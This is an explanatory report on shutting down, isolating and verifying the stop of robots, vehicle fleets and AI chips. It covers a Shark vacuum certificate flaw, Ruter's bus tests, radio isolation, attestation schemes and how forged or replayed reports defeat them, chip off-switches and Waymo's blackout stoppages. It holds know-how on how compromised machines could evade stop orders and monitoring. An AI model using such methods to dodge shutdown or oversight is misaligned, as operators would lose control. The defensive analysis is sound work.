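Robots can also reach each other through their manufacturer's servers, even if they are in different cities. Each connected Shark vacuum has a digital certificate that identifies it to Amazon's cloud. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that the certificate from one vacuum could be used to command others in the same Amazon region. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought, using the certificate from the first to take control of the second. On some models he could also have seen through the camera.

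*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that in 24 hours, tokay0 observed more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 vacuums responded to a test message. There is no public evidence that criminals took over any of these vacuums.

Changing the account password would probably not have protected an owner, because the commands relied on another vacuum's certificate. Disconnecting the vacuum from the internet would have worked, but the lasting fix had to come from the manufacturer. According to Tom's Hardware, tokay0 first reported the flaw on 1 March. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July, more than four and a half months later, with a change on the company's side that owners did not need to install. The company told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from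 Researcher*, 2026).

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another case, in which a software engineer who wanted to steer his new DJI vacuum with a game controller gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums.

Many known flaws in robots may remain unfixed. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, examined 255 published records of weaknesses in robots and found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127. Some of the others may have undocumented fixes.

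### The buses in the mountain

A city bus has a driver, but like many robots it may have a data link that its manufacturer controls. In the summer of 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and Akershus, tested two electric buses to find out what such a link could do. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Ruter tested them in a disused mine inside a mountain, which kept out mobile networks and outside interference, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025). In an ordinary depot, it would be much harder to tell a bus's transmissions from those of nearby phones, cars and buildings.

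Ruter calls this its Lion Cage test, after a Norwegian project on the risks of connected vehicles. Indstøy and Tjomsland's *Lion Cage* lists the methods the project used on a Chinese electric car. About ten experts analyzed the radio spectrum, listened for Bluetooth, intercepted the car's transmitter and tried to break into its systems. They also read patents and Chinese message boards for clues about parts the measurements might miss. They collected data from this one car for two and a half years, which suggests how much work a thorough search takes.

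The Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, unlike the VDL bus. It also had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, that gave access to the system controlling its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. Experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has fixed them.

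Yutong rejects the conclusion. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* quotes the company as calling remote control "technically impossible". Yutong says it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the vehicle's controls. This conflicts with Ruter's finding about what the connection could reach. Thubron points out in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down remotely* that Ruter did not claim Yutong had ever tried to stop a bus.

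Removing the SIM card was the obvious remedy, but press accounts differ on whether Ruter did so. Telegraf.news' *В Норвегии разобрали электробусы популярной в Беларуси китайской марки* reports that Ruter's director announced the company would disconnect the SIM modules in more than 100 buses. Particle.news' *Norway Disables SIM Modules in Chinese E‑Buses After Remote Access Test* claims that Ruter had already removed the cards, and that this also disabled GPS and passenger information.

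Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, write that nobody demonstrated removing the card during Ruter's tests. Isolating the whole communications module that contains it was only proposed. Tjomsland belongs to the Lion Cage project, so his account is probably the most reliable on this point. A Norwegian state secretary has also said there is no basis for calling removal effective. Further tests were due in autumn 2026.

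Removing the SIM card should end mobile data through that card, but it would not affect Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite signals. Breivik and Tjomsland add that an eSIM, a chip that does the work of a SIM card, could be hidden in the electronics. Ruter, however, found only one way in and out to the critical functions of the bus it examined, which would make that bus easy to isolate. Both statements can be true if the other radios have no connection to the battery controls. Newer models with more closely connected systems may be harder to isolate.

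Ruter also proposed delaying incoming data so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. This would keep the benefits of a connection. However, Breivik and Tjomsland note that the manufacturer encrypts the update process and operators can't see into it, so Ruter might be able to hold back an update but not tell what it would do.

Some Finnish operators have disconnected their Yutong buses from the network. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that this ends remote diagnostics and may complicate repairs under warranty. An operator may accept these drawbacks in a crisis but hesitate to disconnect its buses permanently to guard against a theoretical risk.

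### Ways to isolate a machine

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a site that already has the equipment and knows whom to call.

| Method | Who can do it | Likely delay | How to check it | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account or SIM | The account holder, with the cloud or mobile provider | Minutes online, hours or days through customer service | Provider's record of active connections | No remote diagnostics; other radios keep working |
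| Block the robot at the access point | The site's network manager | Seconds to minutes | Access point's list of connected devices | Loss of Wi-Fi reports and stop orders |
| Switch off power to the radios | Someone beside the robot | Seconds, plus the walk | Voltage measured at each radio | Loss of every stop order sent through those radios |
| Remove the antennas | A technician | Minutes to an hour | Signal strength measured nearby | Short-range contact may survive; transmitters may suffer damage |
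| Move it to a shielded room | A laboratory or specialist site | Hours or days | A test radio placed inside | Outside stop orders can't reach it |
| Jam the radio signals | Usually only authorized state bodies | Minutes to hours | Difficult, because jamming also blinds the monitor | Disrupts other people's communications, including emergency calls |

Suspending a SIM card is simple if the robot's owner holds the contract. The contract for the Romanian SIM in the Yutong bus presumably belonged to the manufacturer or a supplier, so Ruter could not simply have asked for a suspension. The account holder should also ask the mobile provider to end any current data session, because barring new connections may not end it immediately. Cloud accounts can have a similar delay. According to Amazon's documentation, its device service disconnects a device within a few minutes after someone deactivates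 the device's certificate.

An access point usually identifies a robot by a hardware address that software can change, so blocking one address is less reliable than switching off the access point. But switching it off affects every other device that uses it, and the manager may lose contact with a truck that is still driving along its released route.

A physical radio switch works without relying on the robot's software if it cuts the radio's power, but some switches only signal the robot's computer to turn the radio off. The maker also has to connect the switch to every radio in the robot, which is difficult if Wi-Fi or Bluetooth shares a chip with something the robot needs to balance. For a fleet of 4,000 robots, the main problem is walking to each one. If each robot takes two minutes, ten people need more than 13 hours.

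Removing an antenna weakens the signal without eliminating it. In open space, a loss of A decibels divides the range by 10^(A/20). If removing the antenna caused a loss of 40 decibels, a radio that used to reach 500 metres would still reach 5. That would cut the robot off from an access point across the yard but not from another robot parked beside it. Many circuit boards also have built-in antennas that can't be unscrewed.

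A shielded room shortens the range of a robot's radios. Walls that weaken signals by 80 decibels divide the range by 10,000, which turns 10 kilometres into 1 metre. A gap around the door can undo much of this reduction, and a cable through the wall can carry signals in and out. Robots in the same room can still communicate with each other, so a suspect robot needs its own room. If the robot is too heavy to carry, someone has to move it there another way while its radios may still work.

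People who can't find or reach a robot's radios may consider jamming, which means transmitting enough radio noise to drown out other signals. Jamming is illegal for almost all of them. US federal law bans private companies and individuals from selling or using jammers, even on their own property. In the UK, deliberate interference with radio communication is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006.

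The law can also apply to someone who blocks a connection without a jammer. In 2014 Marriott agreed to pay $600,000 to settle a case with the US communications regulator after one of its hotels blocked guests' Wi-Fi hotspots. A warehouse operator may refuse a robot access to the warehouse's Wi-Fi, but forcing the robot off somebody else's network could raise the same legal problem.

Jamming can also fail technically because it works by overwhelming receivers. A jammer next to a robot may block commands to the robot while a distant receiver still picks up its transmissions. The jammer would also block the heartbeats of working robots nearby. Those with watchdogs would stop, but others might keep driving, as the trash barrel in New York did.

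All these methods can take away the operator's own stop channel. The operator should stop the robot before the cut and have a person or a wired button ready in case it moves again. A wireless emergency stop can stay on during isolation if its receiver controls only the relays in the motor supply, as in the one García and colleagues built. The robot's computer then cannot exchange data over that radio. If the stop order instead passes through the main computer, as in the Siemens humanoid, the operator has to choose between keeping the remote stop and completing the isolation.

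### What a quiet radio can show

After cutting the links, an operator can monitor the robot's usual frequencies with a radio receiver. If the robot was sending data every second and then stops, the cut has probably worked on that link. This check misses transmissions on frequencies the receiver doesn't cover, and it can't rule out a radio that only receives, because such a radio emits almost nothing while waiting for a command.

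Some transmitters are silent nearly all the time. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes a service Hubble Network is building to let Bluetooth chips send short messages to satellites. The chip waits for a satellite to pass overhead, then sends up to 13 bytes in less than a second, at about 125 bits per second. That is enough for a position and a short status code. A robot would need Hubble's software on its Bluetooth chip to do this.

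If a robot sends one such message a day, an operator who monitors the right frequency for a randomly chosen hour has about a 1-in-24 chance of catching it. If the operator splits that hour equally among 20 frequency bands, the chance falls to about 1 in 480.

The value of an hour's silence therefore depends on how likely a working link was to transmit during that hour. If p is the operator's initial estimate that the robot has a working link, and d is the chance that the receiver would detect it, then the probability of a link after hearing nothing is

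p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

An operator may initially estimate a 20% chance that a disconnected robot still has a working link. If a receiver that would detect the link 99% of the time picks up nothing, the estimate falls to about 0.25%. If the link transmits only once a day, an hour of silence lowers the estimate only to about 19%.

An operator can get better evidence that a robot has stopped transmitting by recording its signals before disconnecting it and looking for the same signals afterwards. Placing a weak test transmitter beside the robot shows whether the receiver can detect a weak signal from there. The operator can also send harmless requests on every channel the robot is known to have and check for replies. These checks could still miss a hidden radio programmed to ignore such requests or to wait until monitoring ends before transmitting.

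## Ways to verify that a robot or a fleet is off

Even a perfect search for radio signals can't show whether a robot's motors are off. An operator can check the motors through the robot's own software, through separate hardware on the robot, or from outside the robot. The choice matters because whatever made the robot misbehave may also have corrupted its reports.

### Acknowledgements, power sensors and cameras

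Suppose a warehouse truck does not act on one stop order but replies "stopped" to the next. The reply arrives within milliseconds and takes no effort to obtain, but it may come from the same program that failed to act on the first order.

A sensor on the motor supply gives evidence that doesn't depend on that program, but voltage and current show different things. A paused truck may draw almost no motor current, but it can drive off at the next command because the motor supply still has voltage. A truck that has just lost its motor supply can't accelerate, but it may still be coasting. Leftover voltage also drains slowly after a cut, as Fabian and colleagues found with the rescue robot Athena, so a voltage sensor may detect the cut late.

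A voltage sensor used to verify that a robot is off has to cover every supply that feeds the motors. On the US Army's test drone, a sensor on the flight controller alone would have reported a power cut while the rotors were still turning, as the kill switch did.

The sensor's reading then has to reach the operator. If it passes through the robot's main computer, a faulty computer could change it, unless the sensor signs each reading with its own secret key. A separate radio for the sensor avoids the computer but adds another link that the operator has to cut to isolate the robot. An indicator lamp on the robot avoids both problems. It should run on its own battery and light up when the motor supply is dead, so that a broken lamp doesn't make the robot look safe.

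None of this helps much with a humanoid that is balancing on its feet, because its motors need power to hold that safe state. A camera can still show whether the robot is moving, but not whether a still robot is paused or has no power. A frozen video feed also shows a still robot, though a running clock in the picture would reveal the freeze.

Unlike a sensor, a person on site can keep the robot off by unplugging the battery and locking the connector. But the person has to go near the robot, so the camera check should come first.

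The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to large AI services. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a company would confirm that it had carried out a shutdown order, and officials could then check by inspecting the site.

### How attestation works

Attestation is a cryptographic way for a device to give evidence of the software it is running. *SANA* (2016), a paper on checking large networks of devices, describes the usual form as a signed hash of the device's software, produced by dedicated hardware. A hash is a short number calculated from the software, and changing a single bit of the software produces a completely different one. The procedure has four steps:

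1. The operator's server sends the robot a random number that it has never used before.
2. A small protected program on the robot reads the memory that holds the control software and calculates its hash.
3. The protected program combines the hash with the random number and signs the result with a secret key.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

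The random number prevents a compromised robot from replaying an answer it recorded before its software was altered. The protection in the second and third steps matters even more, because without it, malicious software could report the hash of the program it replaced. In SMART, one of the designs for small devices, the measuring program and the key are stored in read-only memory. A separate circuit allows access to the key only while the processor is running instructions from that memory. Other software can start a measurement but can't change the measuring program or read the key.

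Some schemes avoid special hardware by timing the robot's answer, assuming that altered software would take longer to produce the right one. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) describes the assumptions behind this approach as hard to meet in practice. One is a strict estimate of the round-trip time, which a congested radio link doesn't allow.

*A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) notes that a TPM, a dedicated security chip, would raise the price of a small embedded device. The *AsiaCCS Attestation Tutorial* lists cheaper protections already built into commercial microcontrollers. A TPM would add little to the price of a robot that costs as much as a car.

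A matching hash also doesn't prove that a device is behaving as intended. In a code-reuse attack, an intruder makes a device run pieces of its approved code in an order its makers never intended. The code in memory doesn't change, so neither does the hash. Asokan and colleagues leave detecting such attacks to future work. If an AI model controls the robot, the hash can confirm which model file is installed but not what the model will make the robot do.

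### Checking a whole fleet with SEDA

Asokan and colleagues designed SEDA (Scalable Embedded Device Attestation) for swarms in which each device can communicate only with its neighbors. As far as they knew, it was the first attestation scheme for large swarms.

When a device joins, it and its neighbors exchange certificates that state the hash expected from each device. They also set up shared secret keys for checking each other's messages. To start a check, the operator sends a random number to any one device, which contacts its neighbors, which contact theirs. Each device's parent is the first device that contacted it, so these connections form a tree. Every device checks its children, then reports to its parent how many devices below it passed and how many took part.

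In a fleet of seven robots, the first might have two children, each with two children of its own. If one robot at the bottom has altered software, its parent reports that one of two passed, while the other parent reports two of two. The first robot adds these reports to the results for its own two children, which both passed, and signs a total of five out of six. The operator checks the first robot directly from its signed reply and rejects the fleet because all six others should have passed.

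If the robot at the bottom doesn't answer, SEDA leaves it out of both counts. The total is then five out of five, and the check also fails because the operator expects six. The totals don't show which robot failed. An extension adds the identifiers of the failed devices, but this makes the messages longer, so it suits only small swarms or swarms with few failures.

Asokan and colleagues simulated swarms of 10 to 1,000,000 devices, with a delay of 20 milliseconds per radio link. In a tree the running time grew with the logarithm of the number of devices, whereas in a chain or a star it grew in direct proportion. *SEDAT* (2021) summarizes the result as checking a million devices in a matter of seconds. That depends heavily on the chip, as the formula and timings in Asokan and colleagues' paper show. With four children per device, and the radio delay added in both directions, they give roughly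 these totals:

| Devices | 8 MHz chip (SMART) | 24 MHz chip (TrustLite) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 61 s | 0.6 s |
| 1,000,000 | 63 s | 0.8 s |

On the slower chip, the first device spends 57 of those seconds making one digital signature. The total time depends on the shape of the network and very little on the size of the fleet. If 4,000 trucks formed a line in which each could reach only the next, the check would take about three minutes on the faster chip.

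The formula has no term for the amount of software, which is reasonable for a sensor with a few kilobytes of code, but a robot may have gigabytes. Hashing 10 gigabytes at 500 megabytes per second takes 20 seconds, although all the robots could do it at the same time. A warehouse fleet may not need the tree at all, because its server can reach every robot over Wi-Fi and query many of them at once. SEDA is more useful where robots have to relay each other's messages.

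For swarms of more than 100,000 devices, Asokan and colleagues suggest checking a random sample. A sample of about 9% is enough to estimate the share of uncompromised devices to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This would be a poor way to confirm that a fleet has stopped, because an error of one percentage point in a fleet of 100,000 could miss 1,000 robots that are still driving.

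### Moving robots and stolen keys

SEDA assumes that every device stays reachable during the check and that the tree linking them doesn't change. On the slower chip, collecting the reports from 4,000 robots takes about four seconds before the final signature. In that time, a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second travels six metres, far enough to disappear behind a rack. Asokan and colleagues propose forwarding messages between a parent and child that have moved apart, which adds traffic.

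Later researchers looked for schemes better suited to swarms that move. *PADS* (2018) addresses swarms whose connections change constantly, and criticizes SEDA for needing full connectivity throughout the check. *ERASMUS* (2017) has devices measure themselves on a schedule, so the check doesn't depend on reaching all of them at once. *Remote Attestation* (2021) describes swarms that use loosely synchronized clocks to start a check at set intervals. An operator can then get a snapshot of the whole swarm from any device.

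The drawback of periodic self-measurement is that the evidence is older. If the robots measure themselves every ten minutes, a snapshot can be almost ten minutes old, and a truck could have driven 900 metres since it was taken. This delay may be acceptable when an operator is looking for malware that has spread over several days, but it makes the snapshot useless for checking whether a truck obeyed an order sent 30 seconds ago.

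SEDA also assumes that no one physically tampers with the robots. An intruder who opens one robot and extracts its keys can forge the result for that robot and every robot below it in the tree. In the seven-robot example, the keys of one middle robot would let the intruder forge the results for three robots, and the keys of the first robot would be enough to forge all seven. *SANA* makes the same criticism, that tampering with even a few devices undermines the guarantee for the others.

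Asokan and colleagues sketch two defenses. In the first, both a device's parent and its grandparent could check it, which works unless the intruder has tampered with two neighboring devices. The second relies on an intruder needing time to take a device apart. Neighbors exchange heartbeats, and if one device goes silent for longer than a set time, the rest stop trusting it. *slimIoT* (2018) points out that this approach assumes the minimum time for an attack is known. The rest would also stop trusting a warehouse robot that spent too long out of contact in a lift.

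### Approved software in a moving robot

Attestation shows which software a robot had at the moment of measurement, but not whether the robot is off. A truck with approved software passes even if it is driving at full speed or its motor relay has welded shut, and malware could infect it a second later.

A robot also needs a working computer and radio to answer a check. Asokan and colleagues count a silent device as compromised, which makes sense in a search for malware because a missing device isn't working properly, whether or not it is infected. But an operator who has just ordered a power-off wants the robots to go silent. A fleet that had switched itself off completely would fail the check, and any robot that passed would still have its computer on.

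Attestation can still strengthen an ordinary acknowledgement. If the protected program reads the wheel sensors itself and signs the speed together with the operator's random number, malicious software can't forge a report that the truck has stopped. The operator then needs to trust only the protected program and the wheel sensors, but must repeat the request to learn whether the truck stays stopped.

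### Off-switches inside AI chips

Another approach is to make a machine stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run, as a robot with a lease on movement does. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this into AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, to prevent the use of stolen or smuggled chips. The chips would need continuing approval because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded building without an internet connection.

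Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip's results become useless. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up.

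To use a chip without permission, an intruder would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Lasers or voltage spikes can sometimes make a circuit skip a check, but they can seldom do this to thousands of circuits at once. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts this with a rival design that puts enforcement in one processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which gives an intruder a single target.

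Petrie describes a design but reports no prototype. Designing and manufacturing new hardware takes years, and replacing the accelerators already in use takes longer. Chip makers would have to cooperate, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. The owner of a data center deliberately cut off from the internet might worry that other data could leave the same way.

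Such a chip would make a poor emergency stop for a robot. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't cut off legitimate users, but a robot could then keep driving for days after the authorizer refused to renew. The allowance is measured in operations, not hours, so an idle chip keeps the rest of it, just as a VDA truck stuck behind a forklift keeps its released route. The motors may also keep running after the chip stops, so a truck would need a watchdog on its motor controller. A humanoid would probably fall when the chip stopped.

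### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia, whose chips the proposal would affect most, opposes it. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It notes that its chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It favors monitoring software that customers control, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators had summoned it over suspected tracking features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, so it also had a reason to reassure customers.

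Petrie's thousands of blocks largely remove the single point of failure inside the chip, but the signing keys create one outside it. A thief could use the keys to issue unlimited licenses, and destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to approve each license.

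That last rule involves a trade-off. If any three of five parties can approve a license, a thief needs three keys, and it takes three refusals to stop the chips. If all five must approve, theft becomes much harder, but one party can shut down every chip by refusing or by losing its connection. Petrie leaves open who should make these decisions, so his design doesn't answer the objection that a government could misuse the switch, for example by cutting off a rival country's hospitals.

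Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison is only partly fair, because Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip and doesn't let anyone read the owner's data. But owners would still depend on an outside party they can't replace.

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on locating chips. In 2025 Reuters reported that Congressman Bill Foster planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, would only show where chips are, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster plans a separate bill next year requiring advanced processors to have a license to operate. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher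 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, but the act was not yet law.

Nvidia is introducing measures to track its chips, though none of them would turn a chip off. An industry group it belongs to had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could comply. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that some overseas cloud providers must use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

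### Comparing the methods

The last column uses the four levels of confirmation: the order was sent, the robot received it, the robot stopped, and the robot remains stopped. The costs are rough estimates, as are the times for sensors, cameras and people.

| Method | Speed | Cost per robot | What the operator must trust | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software acknowledgement | Milliseconds to seconds | Almost nothing | The robot's software and motion sensors | Received, or stopped if it reports motion |
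| Voltage sensor on the motor supply | Under a second, plus time to coast | Tens of euros | The sensor, its position and its route to the operator | Remains stopped, on level ground and while readings continue |
| Camera | Seconds | Little where cameras already exist | A live picture of the right robot | Stopped |
| Person who unplugs the battery | About two minutes, plus the walk | Wages | The person, and the absence of a second supply | Remains stopped |
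| Attestation | Under a second to over a minute | Nothing to tens of euros | The protected program and its key | None by itself |
| Expiring lease on movement | Lease plus braking time | A few euros for a timer circuit | The timer, the motor cut-off and whoever issues renewals | Remains stopped while nobody renews |
| Off-switch in an AI chip | Up to days | Unknown; about 0.5% of the chip | The chip maker and the key holders | None by itself |

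An operator who can't send someone to each of 4,000 robots can collect motion reports from all of them and compare the reports with the camera pictures. People then need to visit only the robots whose report is missing or doesn't match the picture. If there are 40 of those, one person can unplug them in 80 minutes, plus walking time.

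## Robotaxi fleets: what happens when many vehicles stop at once

Robotaxis, unlike warehouse robots, are scattered across a city, often with passengers inside. A car that stops in the wrong place blocks the traffic behind it. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had more than a thousand such stops on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco.

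### How a company halts its service

The quickest step is to refuse new trips. Customers book through an app, so the company's servers can stop accepting bookings almost at once, but cars carrying passengers still have to finish their trips or let people out somewhere safe. The company can also close an area by drawing a boundary on the map (a geofence) that its cars may not cross. Neither step removes a car already stopped in an intersection.

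To clear the streets, the company can order its cars to pull over or drive back to the depot. A car can pull over only where it finds a free space, and hundreds of cars heading for the same depot can cause another jam. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's public account of the blackout, describes how the company told its cars to park and then brought them back "in waves". If a car can't move by itself, someone has to go and drive or tow it away.

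A partial halt is much easier when there is time to plan it. In November 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide but kept serving city streets, after incidents that included a car driving through a construction zone, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. A halt like this mainly changes which routes the cars may choose, so no car has to stop in the road.

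### The people who answer the cars' questions

When a Waymo car's software cannot determine what to do, it can send a request to a remote assistance agent, a person who answers questions or suggests actions from a distance without driving the car directly. Waymo describes the agent's answers as advice that the software can use or reject. Agents do not continuously watch any vehicle, so an agent may not know that a car has stopped until the car sends a request.

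Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the emergency services.

The median delay for a message between a car and an agent is about 150 milliseconds if the agent is based in the United States and about 250 if the agent is abroad. A question and its answer therefore typically spend a total of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on the network. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering a moving car remotely, but for a car waiting at an intersection, the wait for a free agent matters far more. Axios reports that network delays differ between companies and that each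 company seems to decide for itself how much delay is unsafe.

Waymo's agents can do little to move a car that is stuck. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes a letter in which Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that some American staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo said that, as of February 2026, nobody had done this outside training, which would rule out its use during the blackout.

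### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and then take turns, but sometimes a car first asks an agent to confirm that it may go. Waymo introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation came in faster than the agents could handle them.

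Most of the times below come from Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The rest come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint of a *San Francisco Chronicle* article based on text messages between Mayor Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

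| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells the *Chronicle* that it is still serving the city |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire engine |
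| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| Before 7:00 p.m. | The locations Lurie reported are clear, according to Mawakana |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie so |

Waymo suspended the service nine minutes after the mayor's first text and almost an hour after the surge in requests. Lurie later said he had called Mawakana to ask for the cars to come off the road immediately and that Waymo had complied. Waymo told the commission that it suspended the service because of conditions on the streets. The text messages don't record what the two said on the phone, so it is unclear how much the mayor's request hastened the decision.

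The mayor also had trouble finding out what Waymo had done. A company can know exactly where its cars are and still leave a city without confirmation that they have stopped. Mawakana answered the mayor's first texts with a thumbs-up. More than two hours after the suspension, he still had to ask whether the cars were completely off the roads, and she replied that they had all pulled over or were heading back.

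### What the numbers count

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. That can't be right if only 829 were there, and the authority probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

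Waymo says that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself and that people had to retrieve the rest. This agrees with SFCTA's count of 63 manual retrievals, which is just under 4% of the 1,593 stops. Waymo's count includes cars that had parked out of the way of traffic, so these figures don't mean that 63 cars were blocking intersections, although CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* suggests this. San Francisco's emergency crews moved two of the cars.

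The number of stops is a poor measure of how much harm they did. California counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total also includes ordinary waits in traffic, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. The count would leave out a car that blocked a fire station for 110 seconds, and a car that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes would count the same as a two-minute stop.

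One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, from the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, summarizes hundreds of pages of official records that the magazine *Fast Company* examined. Clusters of cars were a particular problem. Six Waymo cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven blocked a street at Alamo Square.

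### Why stopping was the easy part

The cars stopped without trouble, and any car that got no response to its request stayed where it was, as Waymo had designed it to do. A stopped car is safe for its passengers and nearby pedestrians, but in an intersection it can block an ambulance on its way to someone else. Moving the cars out of the way was harder, because it required people, telephone lines and room on the road.

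Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo. The calls averaged just under six minutes, but one wait lasted 53 minutes, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. Waymo told the city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, so the hotline was slowest when the city most needed to report blocked streets. At least one stranded rider could not reach customer support either, according to Fortune. Meanwhile, calls to the city's 911 line rose by 40%.

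Retrieving stopped cars by hand is slow because crews have to drive through the same traffic jam to reach them. If each car took half an hour, including the drive, ten crews would need more than three hours to move 63 cars.

Fortune reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure". This seems fair, because the confirmation check made sense for one car at one dark traffic light, but Waymo had kept it for a large fleet that could meet hundreds of them in one evening.

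Experts disagree about the remedy. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the jams would have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without asking remote staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Riggs's proposal would remove the queue of requests, but a car that wrongly drives into a dark intersection can kill someone, while waiting unnecessarily usually just delays people. Cummings's proposal keeps the human check but requires enough staff for an event that may happen once in several years.

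### When cars lose their connection

CBS News instead attributes the blackout stoppages to a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from Waymo. Waymo doesn't mention a network failure in its filing. A complete loss of contact would not explain the surge in requests, because the cars needed a connection to send them. Some cars may have lost coverage while others waited for an answer, but the queue of requests is the better-supported explanation for most of the delay.

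Lost connections have stopped robotaxis run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In June 2022, nearly 60 of its cars stopped around San Francisco over about an hour and a half after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages seen by *WIRED*. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach district, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded by crowds at a music festival. Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis also had a mass stoppage in Wuhan in 2026.

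If a car loses its connection, extra agents can't help it and the company can't order it to pull over. It has to rely on the lost-link behaviour its makers programmed in advance. Before it pulls over by itself, it needs to detect what is around and under it. In October 2023, a Cruise car that had hit a pedestrian stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her along the road. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations.

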